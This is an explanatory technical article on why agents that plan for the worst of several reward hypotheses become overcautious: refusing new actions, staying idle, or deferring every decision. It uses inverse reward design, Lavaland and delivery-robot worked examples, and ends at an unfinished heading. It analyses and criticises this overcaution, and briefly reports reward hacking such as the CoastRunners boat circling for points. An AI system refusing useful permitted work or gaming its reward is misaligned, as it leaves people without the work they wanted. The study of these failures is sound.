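# Excessive caution and inaction in agents that plan for the worst-case reward

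## Background: planning when the intended reward is uncertain

An agent is any robot or program that chooses actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent reaches. The agent looks for behaviour that earns the highest total. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, depends on a reward function, as does much of automated planning. A person has to write the reward function, or supply the examples from which a computer learns it, and the result can differ from what that person wanted. As a precaution, the agent can consider several candidates for the intended reward function, called reward hypotheses, and choose a plan that performs acceptably under the worst of them. This keeps the agent away from harms that nobody foresaw, but it can also make the agent refuse useful actions, stand still, or pass every decision to a person. An agent's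 caution is called overconservatism when the agent gives up more value than the prevented harm would justify.

### What a written reward leaves out

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, illustrate reward with a household robot that puts away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for moving the mug nearer the sink and negative reward for breaking it. If the designer instead rewards it for minimising visible clutter, it may push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. The same collection describes a well-known case from 2016, when researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as the reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

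Designers often reward a proxy because they cannot measure what they want. No instrument measures a passenger's discomfort, for example, so, as *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) explains, the designer uses measurable outcomes instead, such as trip duration for time or peak acceleration for collisions. A proxy can also produce behaviour the designer did not intend, as in a traffic example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), where rewarding mean vehicle speed can lead vehicles to block highway on-ramps. Better instruments would not entirely remove the need for proxies. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that human preferences are too complex to codify, so in practice an agent optimises a proxy reward that only approximates the true one.

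A designer who watches the boat circle can rewrite the reward. Testing exposes many of these faults, but not those that involve something absent from the test, such as a kind of ground the robot has not yet encountered. A property of the world that was missing when the designer wrote the reward is called a novel feature. Because it was missing, the evidence gives no information about its value.

### The written reward as evidence

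*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes a way for an agent to take such gaps into account. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target over ground that she expects to be grass or dirt. Her reward favours quick arrival and discourages driving on grass. The robot then encounters lava. Alice never gave lava a sensible value, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into it.

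The method describes a trajectory ξ, meaning the whole course of states the robot passes through, by a list of features φ(ξ), for example the number of steps on grass, on dirt and on lava. A weight for each feature turns the list into a reward:

r(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Each reward hypothesis is one setting of the weights w. The weights that Alice wrote, w′, serve as an observation about the weights she intended, w*. What connects the two is an assumption about designers: they tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the environment they had in mind. In symbols,

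P(w′ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ′)

where φ′ is the average feature list of the behaviour that w′ produces in the training environment, and β expresses how reliable a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the posterior, the probability of each reward hypothesis after seeing the evidence:

P(w | w′) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ′) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior probability, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice might have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops the method from favouring weights that make every behaviour look good. Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those possible rewards, so the method approximates it, either from a finite sample of rewards or by integrating over trajectories. Integrating over trajectories amounts to working out what Alice's reward would make the robot do in training, then treating that behaviour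 as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ′ is zero whatever Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of the calculation. Weights of −100, 0 and +100 explain her written reward equally well, so the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. More generally, rewards that produce the same behaviour in training, including the one Alice wrote, are about equally likely, apart from differences in the prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up in which the designer answers a series of simpler questions, also cannot infer the weight of a feature that the training environment lacks.

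A common reading is that these probabilities describe the agent's uncertainty. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, instead assign the uncertainty to the designer, who could in principle specify her preferences given enough time but does not know beforehand which specification is right. On their reading, the designer can reduce the uncertainty with more effort.

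### From the posterior to a plan

The obvious use of a posterior is to choose the plan with the highest expected reward. If the hypotheses w₁, w₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected reward of a trajectory is

p₁(w₁·φ(ξ)) + p₂(w₂·φ(ξ)) + … = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)·φ(ξ)

The bracket on the right is the mean of the weights. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore behaves as if it were certain of one average reward function, and the spread of the posterior does not affect its behaviour. If lava is equally likely to be worth −100 or +100, its mean is 0, and the robot crosses it whenever that shortens the trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that such planning ignores "the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), similarly pointed out that inference only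 makes the robot uncertain about lava, and that risk-averse planning is needed to keep the robot off it. The equivalence assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward before it acts. An agent that can ask a person about the reward can use its uncertainty even when it maximises expected reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a set of weights from the posterior and planned for the worst of them:

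ξ* = arg max over ξ of ( min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ) )

For each trajectory, the planner finds the sampled weights under which that trajectory earns the least reward. It then picks the trajectory whose lowest reward is highest. Decision theorists call this worst-case rule maximin.

The authors also tried a stricter version that takes the minimum separately at every step sₜ of the trajectory:

ξ* = arg max over ξ of ( sum over t of min over i of wᵢ·φ(sₜ) )

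Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar surfaces, and one sampled hypothesis assigns a very low reward to the first while another assigns a very low reward to the second. The stricter version penalises the route for both surfaces, although no single hypothesis does. In a preliminary comparison, this version kept the robot out of lava substantially more reliably. Both versions also need a reference behaviour whose reward is zero under every hypothesis, and the choice of that behaviour affects which plan is chosen.

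### The Lavaland experiment

Lavaland, the test environment for the method, is a grid on which a robot moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. Under the intended reward, the robot should reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava.

The experiment had four conditions. In two of them the robot received ready-made indicators of terrain:

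- Side effects: the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, lava included, but the designer had considered only a training map without lava.
- Reward hacking: two sensors each reported grass, dirt or target. They always agreed in training, but on a lava cell one reported target and the other grass, so a robot that trusted the wrong sensor could take lava for its goal.

In the other two, each cell produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain, and the data did not label lava. The designer intended rewards of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

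- Raw observations: the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the three known terrains.
- Classifier features: a classifier first assigned every cell to one of the three known terrains, and the reward depended on that label. Lava always received the name of something else.

The experiments compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that used the posterior and planned for the worst case, under each approximation of Z(w). The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and the cautious robots did so less often. Results with raw observations resembled those with ready-made indicators. The classifier condition was much harder for every method, partly because the literal robot had a fair chance of finding a lava cell that the classifier mistook for the target. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without printed values, so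 readers can only estimate the size of the improvement.

The measure counts only lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have a perfect score. The robot also lost little by avoiding everything unfamiliar, because the only unfamiliar terrain on the test maps was harmful. The experiment is good evidence that worst-case planning prevents a certain kind of accident on small grids, but it cannot show how much useful behaviour the robot gives up in return.

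"Inverse Reward Design" notes that a risk-averse robot avoids bad things like lava and also potentially good ones, "like a giant pot of gold". In the formula, lava and gold both have a zero entry in φ′ if the training map contained neither, so with the same prior their weights receive the same posterior. Some sampled hypothesis is likely to give gold a negative weight, and the planner acts on that one. The paper says that follow-up questions to the designer would probably be the key to a remedy.

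Worst-case planning has since become its own branch of reinforcement learning. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward-robust learning as the search for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that performs well against the worst reward in a given set. Many rewards in such a set can lead to identical behaviour, and according to *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the search for the worst one then wastes effort moving among them. The idea also appears in work on training language models on human feedback. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives planning for the mean reward and planning for the worst case as limits of a single formula.

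### A delivery example

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two rules conflict. A delivery robot can stay at the depot, take a familiar route, or take a new route over a surface that was absent when the designer wrote the reward. Ten reward hypotheses, H1 to H10, are equally likely. Staying is the null action (doing nothing) and is worth 0 under all of them.

| Plan | H1 to H8 | H9 | H10 | Lowest value | Mean |
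|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar route | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 1.7 |
| New route | +10 | +1 | −20 | −20 | 6.1 |

The mean for the New route is (8 × 10 + 1 − 20) / 10 = 6.1, the highest of the three, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. The worst-case rule compares each option's lowest value (0, −1 and −20) and picks Stay, even though each route is better than Stay under nine of the ten hypotheses. The rule does not use probabilities, so it would still pick Stay if H9 and H10 had one chance in a million each, provided that both remained among the hypotheses considered.

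However, planning for the mean reward is not always right. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) contrast a self-driving car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unknown floor pattern in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. The car should treat the object as a hazard because a mistake could be catastrophic, whereas a mistake by the vacuuming robot would be much less serious.

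### Three forms of excessive caution

An agent may refuse useful new actions while continuing familiar work. The pot of gold is one example. Another, from Brown and colleagues, is a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. The delivery robot would behave this way if the designer could rule out H9. The Familiar route would then have a lowest value of +2, and the robot would choose it under the worst-case rule. It would deliver parcels but never try the New route.

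An agent that stays in place loses more, because it also gives up familiar work. The delivery robot does this when it considers all ten hypotheses. This is a case of paralysis, which means choosing the null action even though another action is better under nearly all hypotheses. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. By contrast, one version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' planner makes the robot stay put when its reward estimates vary widely, and they considered this desirable. Whether standing still is prudent or wasteful depends on what the agent could otherwise have achieved and on whether standing still is safe.

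Constant deferral can arise when the agent has a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action in its place. michaelcohen describes such an agent, designed with Marcus Hutter, whose degree of pessimism the builder can set. The more pessimistic the agent is, the more observations it needs before it acts for itself. michaelcohen leaves open how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. In Shah's reading, it might defer every time, in which case the parcels would still go out but a person would choose every route.

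## Why a worst-case planner prefers to do nothing

### The veto condition

Let Vᵢ(a) be the value of plan a under reward hypothesis i, so that the plan's score under the worst-case rule is min over i of Vᵢ(a). A null action that is worth 0 under every hypothesis scores 0, so another plan displaces it only if

Vᵢ(a) > 0 for every hypothesis i.

Under this veto condition, one hypothesis that gives a plan a negative value is enough to rule the plan out. The delivery robot's Familiar route is ruled out because it loses one unit under H9. Raising its value under the other nine hypotheses from 2 to 2,000 would make no difference. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) observed this "blindness to success" in simple risk-averse planners of this kind.

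The same condition appears in economics. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to decide, for example, which workers should receive job training when hidden factors such as motivation affected who took it in the past. Such data give only a range for the effect of training. Suppose the range for some group runs from a loss of $500 to a gain of $2,000. One of the paper's two criteria is the worst-case improvement over an existing policy. Because the range contains zero, this criterion keeps the existing decision for the group, whether or not that decision is to train them. Starting training could lose $500, and stopping it could lose $2,000.

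### Randomising between the routes

A planner may also choose at random between plans, which sometimes protects it against several hypotheses at once. Suppose the delivery robot takes the New route with probability p and the Familiar route with probability q, and otherwise stays. Its expected reward is

- under H9: p − q
- under H10: −20p + 2q

A mixture beats Stay only if both numbers are positive. Under H9, this requires more New than Familiar (p > q), while under H10 it requires more than ten times as much Familiar as New (q > 10p). No mixture meets both requirements, and every mixture that includes a route scores below zero.

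An agent that maximises expected reward would also stay at the depot if it assigned probability 0.9 to H9 and 0.1 to H10. The Familiar route would then have an expected reward of −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7, and the New route 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The minimax theorem guarantees that some such belief exists whenever no mixture beats the null action. The worst-case planner behaves as if it held this belief, which assigns zero probability to the eight hypotheses that favour both routes.

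Mixing does help when the possible losses are milder. If the New route lost only 1 under H10, the robot could take it 60 percent of the time and the Familiar route 40 percent. It would earn 0.2 under both H9 and H10 and more under the rest, so it would leave the depot.

### A continuous range of weights

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a planner can consider a continuous region of weights instead of a list of cases. A common choice is an ellipsoid centred on the mean weights μ. Its shape comes from the covariance matrix Σ, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together, and its size from a radius κ. The ellipsoid contains every w that satisfies

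(w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ) ≤ κ²

A plan with features φ then has the lowest value

min over w of w·φ = μ·φ − κ√(φᵀΣφ)

This follows from writing w = μ + Σ^(1/2)u, where u is any vector of length at most κ. The reward is then μ·φ + u·(Σ^(1/2)φ). It is lowest when u has length κ and points opposite to Σ^(1/2)φ, which subtracts κ times the length of Σ^(1/2)φ from the mean reward μ·φ. That length is √(φᵀΣφ), the standard deviation of the plan's reward. A null action with φ = 0 has a lowest value of 0, so the veto condition now requires a plan's mean reward to exceed κ standard deviations.

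The more a plan touches novel features, the larger the penalty. In another example, suppose that delivering a parcel is worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each cell of a new surface is worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The two weights are uncorrelated, and κ is 2. A delivery that crosses n cells of the new surface then has a lowest value of 10 − 2√(1 + 9n²), which is 8 with no contact, 3.7 with one cell and −2.2 with two. The robot would do nothing rather than cross two cells, even though the mean is 10 in all three cases. As with lava, more evidence from an environment without the surface would not reduce the penalty.

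A plan that scores worse than the null action still scores worse when scaled down, because halving every feature count halves both the mean and the penalty.

Research on training language models from human feedback uses the same formula. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), people compare pairs of responses, and the inverse of the data's covariance replaces Σ, so the kinds of response that the comparisons rarely covered carry the largest penalties. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the planner also assumes the worst weights in an ellipsoid around the estimated ones.

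However, uncertainty alone does not favour standing still. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) considers a separate uncertain reward for each state-action pair, with the rewards jointly confined to a ball. The penalty depends on how often the agent visits each pair, and it grows as the visits become more concentrated. With a Euclidean ball, 100 steps in one pair incur ten times the penalty of one step in each of 100 pairs. A robot that stands in one place concentrates its visits as much as possible, so it would incur the largest penalty unless the planner treats the reward for standing there as known.

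### The reference point

The planner's reference point is the behaviour whose reward it fixes at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why it matters with a choice between two actions, a₁ and a₂, whose features are φ₁ and φ₂. Suppose the designer adds a constant list φ₀ to both feature lists. Under weights w, each action's reward changes by w·φ₀. The expected rewards of both actions change by the same amount, so a planner that maximises expected reward makes the same choice as before. But w·φ₀ may differ between hypotheses about the weights, so the shift can change which hypothesis is worst for each action, and therefore which action a worst-case planner chooses.

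If the shift is −φ₂, the features of a₂ become zero, so a₂ is worth 0 under every hypothesis. The planner then selects a₂ unless a₁ is better under every weight in the posterior. A shift of −φ₁ would give a₁ the same advantage. Whenever the hypotheses disagree about which action is better, the location of zero determines which one the planner chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this clearly undesirable, since the zero of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary.

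The same paper proves that adding a constant to all the training features leaves the posterior unchanged. The builder therefore cannot infer the zero point from the evidence and has to choose it on other grounds.

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared decision rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom says that adding a constant to every entry in one column of a decision table should not change the recommended row. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call this bonus invariance, and maximin violates it. In the delivery example, each hypothesis is a column, and changing the reference point adds a different constant to each column.

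We make the Familiar route the reference by subtracting its value from every entry in the same column. Stay becomes −2 under every hypothesis except H9, where it becomes +1. The New route becomes +8 under H1 to H8, +2 under H9 and −22 under H10. The table gives the lowest values under this and the other possible references.

| Reference point | Stay | Familiar route | New route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
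| Stay | 0 | −1 | −20 | Stay |
| Familiar route | −2 | 0 | −22 | Familiar route |
| New route | −10 | −8 | 0 | New route |

With the Familiar route as the reference, the robot repeats its usual work instead of standing still, so the parcels go out, but it still never tries the New route. The worst-case planner chooses the reference in every row because no plan in this example beats another under all ten hypotheses. An expected-reward planner would take the New route each time, because changing the reference shifts all three mean rewards by the same amount.

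In the last row, the worst-case rule selects the plan that might lose 20, which should worry anyone building such an agent. The rule protects against losses relative to the reference, so it offers little protection when the reference is itself dangerous.

### Which reference to choose

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references in Lavaland:

- Initial state: the features of the starting state become zero, so the robot falls back on staying put.
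- Training feature counts: the average features φ′ from the training environment become zero. The robot falls back on behaviour that resembles what the written reward produced in training.
- Log normaliser: the planner subtracts a different amount cᵢ for each hypothesis, which measures how much reward the environment offers under it.

The amount in the last case is

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ

where the integral covers all trajectories ξ. The difference wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ is the log-probability that a nearly optimal agent with weights wᵢ would follow ξ. No fixed behaviour is worth zero here. The robot instead falls back on a trajectory that would be reasonably likely under all the sampled hypotheses.

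If the delivery robot's three plans are the only trajectories, the integral becomes a sum, and the amount subtracted is about 10.0 under H1 to H8, 1.4 under H9 and 2.1 under H10. The lowest values are then −10.0 for Stay, −8.0 for the Familiar route and −22.1 for the New route, so the robot takes the Familiar route. Stay scores badly because the subtraction turns a missed gain of 10 into a loss, much as a measure of regret would.

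Training feature counts did best in the authors' preliminary comparison. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant that the robot could usually find a path like those it would have taken in training, despite the lava. They expected the best choice to depend on the situation, and the result may not generalise beyond small grids where a familiar path was nearly always available. When training counts are used as the reference with an ellipsoid, the planner also penalises every departure from them, including improvements, in proportion to the uncertainty about the features involved.

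*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* suggests a similar rule of thumb, subtracting the most common list of features in the data. In its example, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second weight but not the first, because both responses have the same first feature. If (0, 0) is subtracted, the unknown first weight dominates both penalties. Subtracting (1, 0) instead cancels the shared feature, so the penalty reflects only the second weight, which the comparisons cover.

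According to the paper, subtracting a constant list of features does not change the resulting policy. This is true for expected reward but not for the penalised objective. With (0, 0) as the reference and a very uncertain first weight, the two responses have almost equal penalties, so the planner picks the one with the higher mean. With (1, 0) as the reference, it picks the response (1, 1) only if that response's mean advantage exceeds its whole penalty. A poorly chosen reference can therefore make the planner either less or more cautious than its builder wanted.

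An experiment with language models gives some idea of the practical effect. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) presents a method that plans for the worst reward in an ellipsoid and subtracts the reward of reference responses, which can be any acceptable answers, to avoid excessive pessimism. On a summarisation dataset, the resulting model's answers were better than those of a version without references in 74 percent of comparisons and worse in 17 percent. The advantage was much smaller on a dialogue dataset, where they were better in 36.5 percent and worse in 30.5 percent.

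"Doing nothing" can also mean that the agent is absent, rather than present and in the way. Marklund and colleagues use the value attained when no agent is deployed as the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance. In this baseline, people go on working and may improve things. They add that a robot that knocks over a vase falls below the threshold but has hardly caused a catastrophe. The veto condition doesn't distinguish between minor and catastrophic harm, so with this baseline as its reference, a worst-case planner would refuse a plan that might break a vase as firmly as one that might destroy a city, provided that the null action was available.

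Marklund and colleagues grade losses on a scale from the baseline down to "orthogonal value", the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A builder could use a similar scale to decide how far below zero a plan's lowest value may fall before the planner rejects it.

### When inaction is not the winner

Suppose the parcel in the delivery example may contain urgent medicine, and leaving it at the depot is worth −30 under H1. Everything else stays the same. The lowest values are now −30 for Stay, −1 for the Familiar route and −20 for the New route. The robot therefore takes the Familiar route, and even the New route ranks above Stay.

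The builder gets this result only if the table includes the cost of staying. If the initial state is the reference point, Stay goes back to zero under H1, while the Familiar route rises to +32 and the New route to +40. The Familiar route's lowest value is still −1, under H9, and the New route's is still −20, under H10, so the robot stays at the depot with the medicine. Subtracting the reference turns the harm of waiting into a bonus for leaving, which has no effect under the worst-case rule because only the lowest values are compared.

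Robust methods can recommend more activity than ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues reanalysed data on Head Start, an American preschool programme. A method that ignored hidden factors recommended enrolling no children, whereas their robust method recommended giving priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education. But in their data on job training, the ordinary method recommended training nearly everyone, and the robust one became more selective as the allowance for hidden factors grew.

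The rule gives no guidance when every option has the same lowest value. Suppose an eleventh hypothesis assigned −100 to all three of the delivery robot's plans. They would tie, however much they differed under the other ten. Subtracting the value of a reference plan removes this tie, because all three plans are then worth zero under the eleventh hypothesis. But if each plan reached −100 under a different hypothesis, the subtraction would make the rule choose whichever plan the builder had made the reference.

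A tie-break needs as much care as the worst-case rule. In the case of the eleventh hypothesis, comparing the second-lowest values (0, −1 and −20) would make the robot choose Stay again, while breaking the tie by expected reward would make it choose the New route. An agent with a mentor could also defer to the mentor when its options tie.

### Harsanyi and Sunstein on worst-case reasoning

Both problems, inaction and the lack of guidance, are older than reward learning. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who did not know their own place in society would choose its principles by maximin. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied with a choice between a tedious, badly paid job in New York, where the chooser lives, and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin selects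 the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Harsanyi adds that someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement. As the probability of a crash shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under maximin that influence stays the same until the crash becomes impossible. He grants that the rule sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would do about as well. Lavaland is arguably such a case, because the robot lost little by avoiding lava there.

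The example depends on an assumption, which Harsanyi states in passing, that the chance of dying in New York for other reasons is zero. This makes the New York job a null action with a known, tolerable outcome. Without the assumption, death would be the worst outcome of both jobs, and maximin would not favor either one. The example of the pedestrian who refuses to cross the street similarly assumes that the pavement is safe.

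*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) considers situations where no such safe option exists. Sunstein criticizes the strong precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but delays drugs that would save lives. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of fossil fuels. Limits on ground-level ozone prevent some illnesses, but there is evidence that ozone also reduces skin cancer and cataracts. Since every option carries a risk, the principle forbids all of them, including inaction.

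Sunstein attributes the principle's apparent clarity partly to loss aversion. People treat the status quo as a reference point without noticing, so they guard against losses from it but overlook the benefits they forgo by keeping it. Harsanyi's objection is that the rule leads to inaction when the planner regards the null action as safe, whereas Sunstein's is that the rule gives no guidance when the null action is as dangerous as everything else. A robot's builder can face either problem, depending on the value the planner assigns to standing still.

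### The defence of maximin

Defenders of maximin answer that they never meant it for every decision. Sunstein (2024) sets out their case with some sympathy in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Rawls recommended maximin for situations with three features: nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a narrower precautionary principle on these conditions. He illustrates it with a choice between two options, one yielding either $100 or a gunshot wound and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities would be sensible to take the second.

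This reply answers the Chicago example, in which the chance of a crash is known to be tiny and the better job matters a great deal. It also weakens the common charge that maximin presupposes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects that charge for cases of true uncertainty, because it makes no sense to speak of accepting any loss, however large, to avoid a tiny probability of harm when nobody can give the probability.

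This reply limits the principle to far fewer cases. Critics call the narrower principle trivial, because one should obviously avoid a possible disaster when doing so means giving up almost nothing. Disputes arise when avoiding the disaster means giving up a lot. In those cases, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the chooser gives up to avoid it. If one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15, maximin picks the first. That choice is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but hard to justify if it is a minor inconvenience.

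Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong principle as a rule about who must provide the evidence. He argues that it makes firms research the health and environmental risks of their activities instead of leaving others to prove harm. For an agent, the analogous rule would keep a new action off limits until someone shows it to be acceptable. This works if there is a way to supply the evidence, but a planner that cannot learn more about the reward will never take the action.

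Under Rawls's conditions, the delivery robot's choice to stay at the depot is at best partly justified. Its probabilities for the new surface may be unreliable, since they come from the prior and not from evidence. A loss of 20 might also be intolerable, depending on what it represents. But the gains from delivering parcels matter, because they are the reason for having the robot. The conditions do not justify refusing the Familiar route, where the robot could lose at most 1.

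Gardiner adds that the threatened outcomes must be realistic, which keeps far-fetched disasters from determining every decision. But Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already requires a judgement about its probability. A planner's builder makes the same kind of judgement when deciding whether to include H9 and H10 in the list of hypotheses. If the builder removed only H10, the robot would take the New route, whose lowest value would then be +1.

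## How the range of hypotheses and the number of samples increase caution

Few planners work from a list as short as H1 to H10. When the posterior covers a continuous range of weights, the planner draws N samples from it and takes the minimum reward over those samples. The builder must therefore decide, before planning starts, which reward hypotheses the posterior can contain and how many samples to draw. The number of samples affects how cautious the agent is as well as numerical accuracy.

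### The worst of N samples

Adding a hypothesis to the sample can lower a plan's worst-case value but cannot raise it. A null action that is worth 0 under every hypothesis still has a worst-case value of 0. So once the null action has the highest worst-case value, adding more hypotheses to the sample will not make the agent choose to act.

Suppose the delivery robot draws N hypotheses at random, with repeats allowed, instead of considering all ten. It stays at the depot only if the sample contains both H9, which rules out the Familiar route, and H10, which rules out the New route. The probability of this is

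P(Stay) = 1 − 2(0.9)ᴺ + (0.8)ᴺ

Here 0.9ᴺ is the chance of missing H9, and also the chance of missing H10. The last term adds back the chance of missing both, which the formula has subtracted twice. The robot takes the New route if the sample lacks H10, and the Familiar route if the sample contains H10 but not H9.

| N | New route | Familiar route | Stay | Mean value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
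| 5 | 59% | 26% | 15% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 35% | 24% | 41% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 77% | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.04 |

The robot's mean result drops from 4.0 to almost nothing when the sample grows from 5 to 50, even though the larger sample represents the posterior far better. The larger sample brings the robot closer to applying the worst-case rule to all ten hypotheses, and that rule selects Stay. At N = 5, however, the robot has about a 6 percent chance of taking the New route when H10 is true, and so of losing 20. The sample size therefore affects how much risk the robot takes, even if the builder chose it only to save computing time.

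Sampling also makes the planner's choice depend on the hypotheses' probabilities, which the exact rule ignores. A hypothesis with probability p appears in a sample of size N with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If H9 and H10 each had a one-in-a-million chance, a planner with 50 samples would almost never draw either, so unlike the exact rule it would nearly always choose the New route. Liampas compared 10 with 100 samples in a planner that also asks the designer questions.

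### Thin and heavy tails

With a normal (bell-shaped) posterior, the worst sample gets worse slowly. Suppose a plan's value has standard deviation σ. The lowest of N samples then lies, on average, c_N standard deviations below the mean, where

c_N = N ∫ x f(x) F(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

In this formula f is the standard normal density and F(x) is the probability of a value below x. The integral gives the expected value of the largest of N samples, where one sample falls at x and the other N − 1 fall below it. The expected value of the smallest is the same number with a minus sign. The integral equals 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give 4.86 for a million samples and 6.09 for a billion. They also advise against the popular approximation √(2 ln N), which gives 3.53 for N = 500 when the correct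 value is 3.04.

The number c_N affects the penalty in the same way as the radius κ of the ellipsoid. A table from the University of Washington lists c_N as 2.00 for 27 samples, so drawing 27 samples penalises a given plan about as much, on average, as setting κ to 2. For the delivery that crosses one cell of a new surface, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, the expected lowest value is 5.1 with 10 samples and 2.1 with 100. With 1,000 samples it falls to −0.25, and the robot would typically stay at home.

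These figures apply to a plan fixed in advance. A planner that searches thousands of routes tends to find one for which the sample missed the hypotheses under which it does badly, so a small sample protects the planner less than c_N suggests.

c_N grows slowly with N but has no upper limit, so the exact worst case over a normal posterior is minus infinity for every plan whose reward is uncertain. A planner with such a posterior acts only because it takes the worst case over a finite number of samples.

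The sample size matters far more when the posterior is heavy-tailed, meaning that it gives extreme weights much more probability. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. Its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so the median of the worst sample is the natural measure. An expansion by DasGupta and colleagues shows that this median's distance below the centre grows almost in proportion to N, as N/(π ln 2). In units of the distribution's scale, the worst sample typically lies 4.7 below the centre for N = 10, 46 for N = 100 and 459 for N = 1,000. A builder might sensibly choose heavy tails to allow for catastrophes that a normal distribution treats as practically impossible, but with 1,000 samples, hardly any ordinary gain could outweigh the resulting penalty.

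### Priors and novel features

For a novel feature the posterior is the same as the prior, so the builder's guess about the spread of possible weights sets the penalty directly. Doubling the prior's standard deviation doubles it. A completely flat prior over all numbers is not even something a computer can sample from, so the builder has to cut it off somewhere. With a flat prior between −B and +B, the expected minimum of N samples is

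−B (N − 1)/(N + 1)

or −0.82B for 10 samples and −0.98B for 100. Beyond the first few dozen samples, N hardly matters and the cut-off B determines the caution.

The robot's caution also depends on how many features it uses to describe its surroundings. Suppose a patch of ground has k novel features, each with a value of 1, and the priors on their reward weights are independent with standard deviation σ. The reward for crossing the patch then has standard deviation √k σ. Replacing one terrain label with 50 sensor readings would therefore multiply the penalty by about seven, although the ground is the same. The builder can compensate by narrowing the prior on each weight, but must first notice the problem.

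More evidence does not always help. A thousand familiar trips would not change the relative probabilities of H10 and H1 to H8, because these hypotheses differ only about the New route. Past experience also cannot refute the hypothesis that any unprecedented event will be punished.

In inverse reward design, the probability that a designer writes a given reward is an exponential, which is never zero, so Bayes' rule can make a hypothesis extremely improbable but cannot eliminate it. An exact minimum over the hypotheses therefore does not change, while a minimum over sampled hypotheses usually rises because the improbable hypothesis stops appearing in the sample.

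### One minimum per step or one per trajectory

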